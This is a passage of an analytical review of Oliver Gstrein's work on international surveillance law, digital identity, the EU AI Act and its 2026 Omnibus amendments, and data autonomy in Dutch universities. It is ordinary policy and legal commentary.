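The Draft Legal Instrument was later reworked inside the bloc that Gstrein preferred. The Council of Europe's *Working Draft Legal Instrument on Government-Led Surveillance and Oversight* (2022) turns it into guidance on Article 11 of Convention 108+, to become either a recommendation or a model law. It keeps the three-step test and the publicly funded defender for people who do not know that the state is watching them. But its list of permitted purposes now includes the state's "important economic and financial interests", because Article 11 allows them. This loosens a limit that the 2018 drafters had set on purpose. Outside Europe, *Surveillance Law in Africa*, a review of six countries, uses the UN draft as one of its standards for assessing national laws. This influence is modest, but Cannataci had wanted it, since he had always offered the text as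 a model for legislation too.

Convention 108+ has not yet taken effect. It needs 38 ratifications, and Moldova supplied the 34th on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). Ratification has been slow, as the treaty opened for signature in October 2018. But countries outside Europe have ratified it too, including Argentina, Mauritius and Uruguay, and the head of Argentina's data protection authority chairs the treaty's committee.

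The Budapest Convention, in force since 2004, has done better. It has around 80 members, and Papua New Guinea joined in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). Blocs of trust can evidently grow far beyond Europe, but so far they have grown faster where the treaty helps police obtain evidence than where it protects personal data.

In December 2022 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted a declaration with the EU on government access to personal data held by companies. Its shared principles include a legal basis, prior approval, independent oversight and redress, and they apply to national security as well as policing. The United States had rejected talks on the UN draft in 2018 but accepted this text. That supports Gstrein's view that like-minded states can agree on more than the whole world can. However, the declaration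 is not binding and does not cover data that agencies intercept themselves, as the NSA did in many of the programmes Snowden revealed.

The UN Cybercrime Convention is harder to fit into his argument. Russia used the 2018 debate in Geneva to promote its own information security treaty, and it later started the cybercrime negotiations. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and more than 65 states, including China, Russia and many EU members, signed it in Hanoi the following October. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Countries that join will have to help each other collect electronic evidence of serious crimes, but the safeguards depend largely on each country's own law. EFF warned during the negotiations that the human rights provisions were not strong enough.

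Governments with very different ideas of privacy have agreed on a universal treaty, so Gstrein was too pessimistic about such treaties in general. But that treaty mainly gives governments more access to data, and his pessimism about a universal treaty to restrain surveillance has so far been justified. States also shield surveillance from regional law, and the EU's AI Act exempts national security.

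In March 2026 Cannataci's successor, Ana Brian Nougrères, told the Human Rights Council that the law still has gaps. Most rules on international data flows assume that a company in one country sends data to a recipient in another. Her report, summarised in CADE's *UN privacy expert warns of legal gaps* (2026), deals with organisations that collect data online directly from people abroad. In such cases there may be no sender in the person's own country for its regulator to act against. She asked states to consider a treaty on the protection of personal data, and to apply their own privacy laws beyond their borders in the meantime. Gstrein and Zwitter had warned in 2021 against relying on this kind of extraterritorial application.

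States were more receptive than in 2018. India (2026) agreed that cross-border data flows leave people unprotected. In the Netherlands' *Interactive Dialogue* statement, the delegate complained of collectors who are "legally absent from our jurisdictions". The EU, in its diplomatic service's statement, *HRC61* (EEAS, 2026), also spoke of possible loopholes and welcomed the report's ideas. But these governments were talking about foreign entities that harvest their residents' data, and they can admit a gap there without giving up much, whereas in 2018 Cannataci had asked them to restrain their own agencies.

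### Digital identity and the accident of birth

Gstrein's work on digital identity deals with a related state power, deciding who a person officially is. In 2020 he and the citizenship scholar Dimitry Kochenov wrote about systems that use distributed ledgers, the best-known kind being blockchains. A distributed ledger is a record that many computers keep in identical copies, following a common procedure for accepting new entries. In a blockchain, each new block of entries also contains a short code calculated from the block before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain that follows, and the other computers can detect this.

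An identity system can keep personal details off the ledger. A university can sign a digital diploma, which the graduate keeps on her phone, and publish on the ledger only the key needed to check the signature. An employer can then verify the diploma without calling the university. A state can issue proof of nationality in the same way, and a border guard on another continent can check it in a second.

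Gstrein and Kochenov worried about the consequences of digital identity working well. Paper systems enforce the differences between citizenships unevenly, because documents go missing and officials use their discretion. A reliable digital credential could enforce them at every border, bank and employer. In the article's subtitle, they ask whether the technology is paving the way to a "neo-feudal brave new world". Later that year, Gstrein warned again that rushing to adopt digital identities could widen the gap with less developed parts of the world.

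The feudal comparison is partly right about inherited status, but it leaves out people who have no papers at all, whom the World Bank has numbered at around 850 million. Without proof of identity it is difficult to open a bank account, claim a benefit or inherit land, so a cheap and reliable credential could reduce inequality even if these people's passports remained weak. The focus on ledgers is also dated. India has enrolled more than a billion people in Aadhaar, its national identity system, using a central database, so if a digital credential makes citizenship more rigid, it can do so with ordinary technology.

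Zwitter, Gstrein and Yap took a more hopeful view in *Digital Identity and the Blockchain*, also published in 2020. They examined "self-sovereign" identity, in which people hold their own credentials and decide what to show to whom. A technique called zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets someone prove that she is over 18 without revealing her date of birth. They thought that identity management was changing from a task each office did for its own purposes into a basic service that many other services depend on, and that individuals could gain control while governments and companies lost it. They also warned that technology would not settle questions such as privacy or what happens to people who lose access to their credentials, and they called for early, detailed decisions on governance.

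The two articles are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. Self-sovereign identity lets people choose which credentials to show, but the state still decides which ones they get. A refugee may have full control over a digital document that no country accepts. EU member states must offer their citizens and residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Users will be able to share single facts, such as their age, much as Zwitter, Gstrein and Yap described. The wallet does not need a distributed ledger, and it does not give users any right to cross borders beyond those they already have through their nationality.

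## The EU AI Act and digital autonomy

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. The draft dealt mostly with product standards for the single market. Many observers had expected a law like the GDPR, since an expert group had already drawn up ethical guidelines and European data law rests on fundamental rights. In *European AI Regulation*, Gstrein (2022) asked whether the EU had put its influence as a standard-setter before human dignity, and concluded that he could not yet answer yes or no.

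He thought the draft borrowed from perhaps too many legal traditions, combining product checks, outright bans and "sandboxes" where companies could try out risky systems under supervision. He was not optimistic about enforcement either, since 22 data protection authorities had recently reported that their budgets did not cover their existing work. He predicted that the AI Act would be flawed and influence other countries less than the GDPR, but would still give lawmakers elsewhere a starting point. His prediction has held up so far. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, also puts extra duties on high-impact uses, but AI laws have not yet spread as widely as data protection laws, which 157 countries had when he wrote.

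### A hybrid law

Two years later the Act was finished and Gstrein was more hopeful. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes it as a hybrid. Most of it works like the law on lifts or toys, under which a manufacturer must show that a product meets safety standards before selling it. Other parts protect fundamental rights directly, such as the ban on social scoring and the limits on police use of live facial recognition. The mixture was a compromise between the European Parliament, which tried in 2023 to put rights at the centre, and France, Germany, Italy and others, which wanted lighter rules for industry. Negotiators reached it that December after a 36-hour session.

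The article's main claim is that the Act marks a shift from reactive to proactive governance, in which elected legislators define the terms and set duties before a product reaches the market, instead of leaving the definitions to companies and repairing the damage later. This fairly describes the rules on high-risk systems, but it is harder to accept for systems like ChatGPT, which by the article's account took the legislators by surprise. ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and Parliament's version of the Act that June was the first to deal with such systems fully.

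### The rules for general-purpose models

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, places heavy duties on high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, requires transparency for some others and leaves the rest unregulated. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products, so it has no single use to classify. The legislators put the rules for such models in a separate chapter.

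Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content used to train it and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers must also give documentation to companies that build on the model and, on request, to the authorities. Those who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, whose failures could spread through many products at once.

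Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 10 trillion tokens, the fragments of text it learns from. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the two figures by each other and by six to estimate the computation used in training, which gives 3×10^25 arithmetic operations. This exceeds the threshold of 10^25, so the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The company has two weeks to notify the Commission, though it may argue that its model is an exception. It must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against intruders.

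If the company breaks these rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion, and €15 million for a start-up with a turnover of €100 million. The duties began to apply in August 2025 and the fines a year later.

Gstrein and colleagues found the threshold oddly precise compared with the Act's other criteria for systemic risk, which are vague. They suspected that the legislators had stopped working out the technical details and instead given officials the means to investigate the biggest models. Another problem is that the threshold measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. If new methods produce an equally capable model with a third of the computation, that model may fall below the threshold. The Commission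 can still designate such a model individually, but only if it becomes aware of it.

### Three doubts

Gstrein and his co-authors ended with three doubts about whether the Act would work, the first of which was enforcement. The new AI Office, which is part of the Commission, had to find enough experts quickly, and every member state had to choose its own authorities. Under the GDPR, critics had accused the Irish data protection authority of being too cautious with the American companies that have their European headquarters in Ireland. The legislators avoided this problem for general-purpose models by putting the Commission in charge.

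The second doubt was about democratic legitimacy, since officials would settle many of the details that politicians had left open. The article compares this with the phase-out of incandescent light bulbs between 2009 and 2013. Legislators had passed a broad directive on energy-saving design, the Commission decided how it applied to bulbs, and people who liked their old ones were angry that "the Commission" had taken them away. Under the AI Act, Parliament and the member states can at least revoke the powers they have delegated.

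The third doubt was whether the Act could keep up with the technology. Data protection law had been developing since the 1970s when the GDPR codified it, whereas general-purpose AI was new and Europe had less influence over it than the United States or China. This doubt conflicts with the second. The 2021 draft listed AI techniques in an annex that the Commission could change easily, and Gstrein worried in 2022 that such annexes might undermine democratic processes. The final text defines AI in the main body of the law, which is more democratic, but updating the definition requires a full legislative procedure. The training threshold is probably about as good a compromise as one can get, because the Commission may change it but Parliament or the member states can block the change within three months.

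### A story without a plot

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the Act before most of it applied. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is one of a series of ten packages to simplify EU law. Gstrein (2026) responded in his March essay, *The EU AI Act*, that the story of the AI Act had "lost its plot".

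Gstrein argued that the Commission had nothing to connect its slogan that Europe needs less regulation with the complaints it had gathered in workshops with companies and other interested parties. The Commission turned those complaints into technical amendments that even specialists found hard to follow. He accepted that cutting pure paperwork saves businesses money at once, but argued that removing rules on how to design safe systems does not lead directly to innovation. He saw the result as more legal uncertainty, which helps companies that act first and ask questions later. He called on Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, to give the law a political purpose again.

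He argued that Europe lacks the investment and infrastructure its organisations need to use AI as well as research it. As evidence, the 2024 article had already cited the European Court of Auditors, which found that EU and national measures were poorly coordinated and that investment had not kept pace with competitors elsewhere. It also cited a consultancy's white paper, which reported that companies worried more about access to capital than about the Act. But the cost of a safety assessment is a much greater burden for a firm with twenty employees and little funding than for Google, so a shortage of capital is also a reason to keep compliance costs low.

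The European Commission justified the proposal on these grounds, promising to strengthen competitiveness and reduce burdens while keeping its standards high. Industry had pressed harder, with the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asking for a two-year pause in July 2025. Their best argument was that the technical standards companies can follow to show compliance with the Act were late. Without them, a manufacturer would have to guess what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight means, then redo the work when the standard appeared. Makers of medical devices and machinery also complained that they had to satisfy two sets of safety rules for one product.

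Other critics think the Act was badly designed from the start. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, whom Gstrein often cites, objected in 2021 that the draft left much of the checking to companies and much of the detail to private standards bodies. Unlike the strength of a lift cable, the acceptable level of discrimination by a hiring system cannot be determined by measurement. On this view, the Act was flawed long before the Omnibus. Gstrein came close to saying so in 2022, and the "grande ambition" he mourns in the essay seems greater than that of the draft he analysed then.

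In the essay, he defends the product-safety approach as an acceptable, pragmatic choice because the EU is good at regulating markets. He adds that it might help to "push back on AI exceptionalism" and treat AI more like other technologies, and refers to *Every wave carries a sense of déjà vu* (Han, Gstrein et al., 2025), an article he wrote with colleagues at Groningen. In it, he and his co-authors compare the push for AI with earlier "computerization movements", campaigns to spread computers through society. They find a recurring pattern in how such movements start, gather momentum and spread, and conclude that shared beliefs about the future matter as much as the technology.

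That is a good reason to distrust promises about AI, but a weaker reason to regulate it under ordinary product rules. The web also arrived with exaggerated promises, but it still changed most of retail and the press. Comparing AI with other products works best for systems with one job, such as software that reads X-rays, and works badly for general-purpose models, as Gstrein and his co-authors themselves explained in 2024.

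### The Omnibus becomes law

Gstrein wrote that it would take "a legislative miracle" to pass the Omnibus within a couple of weeks, and that organisations should prepare to comply with the whole Act in August 2026. He was right about the couple of weeks, as it took about four months. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments on 26 March and the text agreed with the Council on 16 June. The Council approved it on 29 June, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. The regulation postponed those rules by sixteen months, so a company that followed his advice was ready for them earlier than it needed to be.

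| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market by August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
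| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |

The regulation's stated reasons support his doubt about enforcement. Standards and national authorities were late, and the legislators concluded that starting on time would have raised costs without good reason. The text also fits his description of the reform as piecemeal. Its first article makes 43 numbered changes to the AI Act, some of which only delete two items from an annex.

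The delay will also extend beyond the new dates. A company that has sold a high-risk system before the rules apply may keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

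Parliament and the Council did, however, do some of what Gstrein had asked. They set fixed dates for the high-risk rules to start, whereas the Commission had wanted the start to depend on when standards were ready. They kept a public register that the Commission had wanted to cut back. They also added the ban on "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs. They justified it by the victims' human dignity, the value that Gstrein had feared the Act would neglect. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and those whose providers have not taken reasonable precautions against it.

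The European Union also strengthened enforcement. If the same company makes both a general-purpose model and the chatbot that runs on it, the AI Office now supervises both, with exceptions for areas such as policing and banking. It can inspect companies' offices, demand access to their systems and impose daily penalties if they refuse to cooperate. This reduces the risk of another dispute like the one over Ireland, if the AI Office gets the staff it needs.

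The Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the law as a step towards a more competitive Europe. Few of the parties in Parliament were satisfied. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the liberals and several groups on the right thought the simplification did not go far enough. The Greens and the Left welcomed the nudification ban but said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act. Gstrein had written in March that businesses, civil society and governments were all unhappy, and adoption did little to change that.

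### Digital autonomy

A better AI Act will not solve Europe's main problem if that problem is a lack of its own infrastructure. Gstrein's work on digital autonomy deals with this dependence more directly. European politicians usually speak of digital sovereignty, and the University of Groningen lists a media appearance in which he discussed the question "European Digital Sovereignty or Data Autonomy?" Sovereignty normally belongs to a state, while autonomy in Gstrein's sense also belongs to people and institutions. A government that built a national cloud and made every university use it would gain sovereignty, but the universities might have no more say than before.

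There is a Data Autonomy Index as well as the yearbook that Gstrein edits. Any such index has to measure autonomy by counting something, and the obvious counts can mislead. For example, a university that buys from five American companies may look more dependent than one that buys everything from a single supplier, but could find any one of its suppliers easier to leave.

Gstrein has applied the idea to his own sector in *Enacting Data Autonomy Strategies*, on universities in the Netherlands, and in *Onder controle*, a manifesto for a responsible digital future in higher education. Dutch universities are a good test case because they have worried about dependence on technology companies for years. In 2019 their rectors warned in a national newspaper that it threatened academic independence. The worry became more concrete in May 2025, when the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor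 of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost access to his Microsoft email after American sanctions. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court.

The University of Groningen is trying to reduce its own dependence on big tech, and press coverage differs on its chances. One Dutch headline on Gstrein's staff page says this is not easy because big tech "is everywhere". Another introduces an explanation of how the university can break free, since "we really can do without them".

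The first headline is probably more accurate for now. Staff and students at Groningen have long used Google for email and shared documents. An email account often also gives access to calendars, video calls and other services, so replacing one program means changing several. Colleagues at other universities will also keep sending researchers links to Google and Microsoft files.

Universities can also gain control without leaving their current providers. In 2021 SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, helped negotiate better privacy terms with Google after an assessment found serious risks in Google's education software. A single university could not easily have done this. Buying from a European company does not guarantee autonomy. Gstrein and his co-authors mention Mistral, a French AI company known for its open models, which was criticized in 2024 for partnering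 with Microsoft. An open model gives a university more control if the university can run it on its own computers, because the university then decides what happens to the data and nobody can withdraw the service.

It would then have to protect those computers itself. In December 2019 criminals encrypted servers at Maastricht University, including some of its backups, and the university paid about €200,000 to get its files back.
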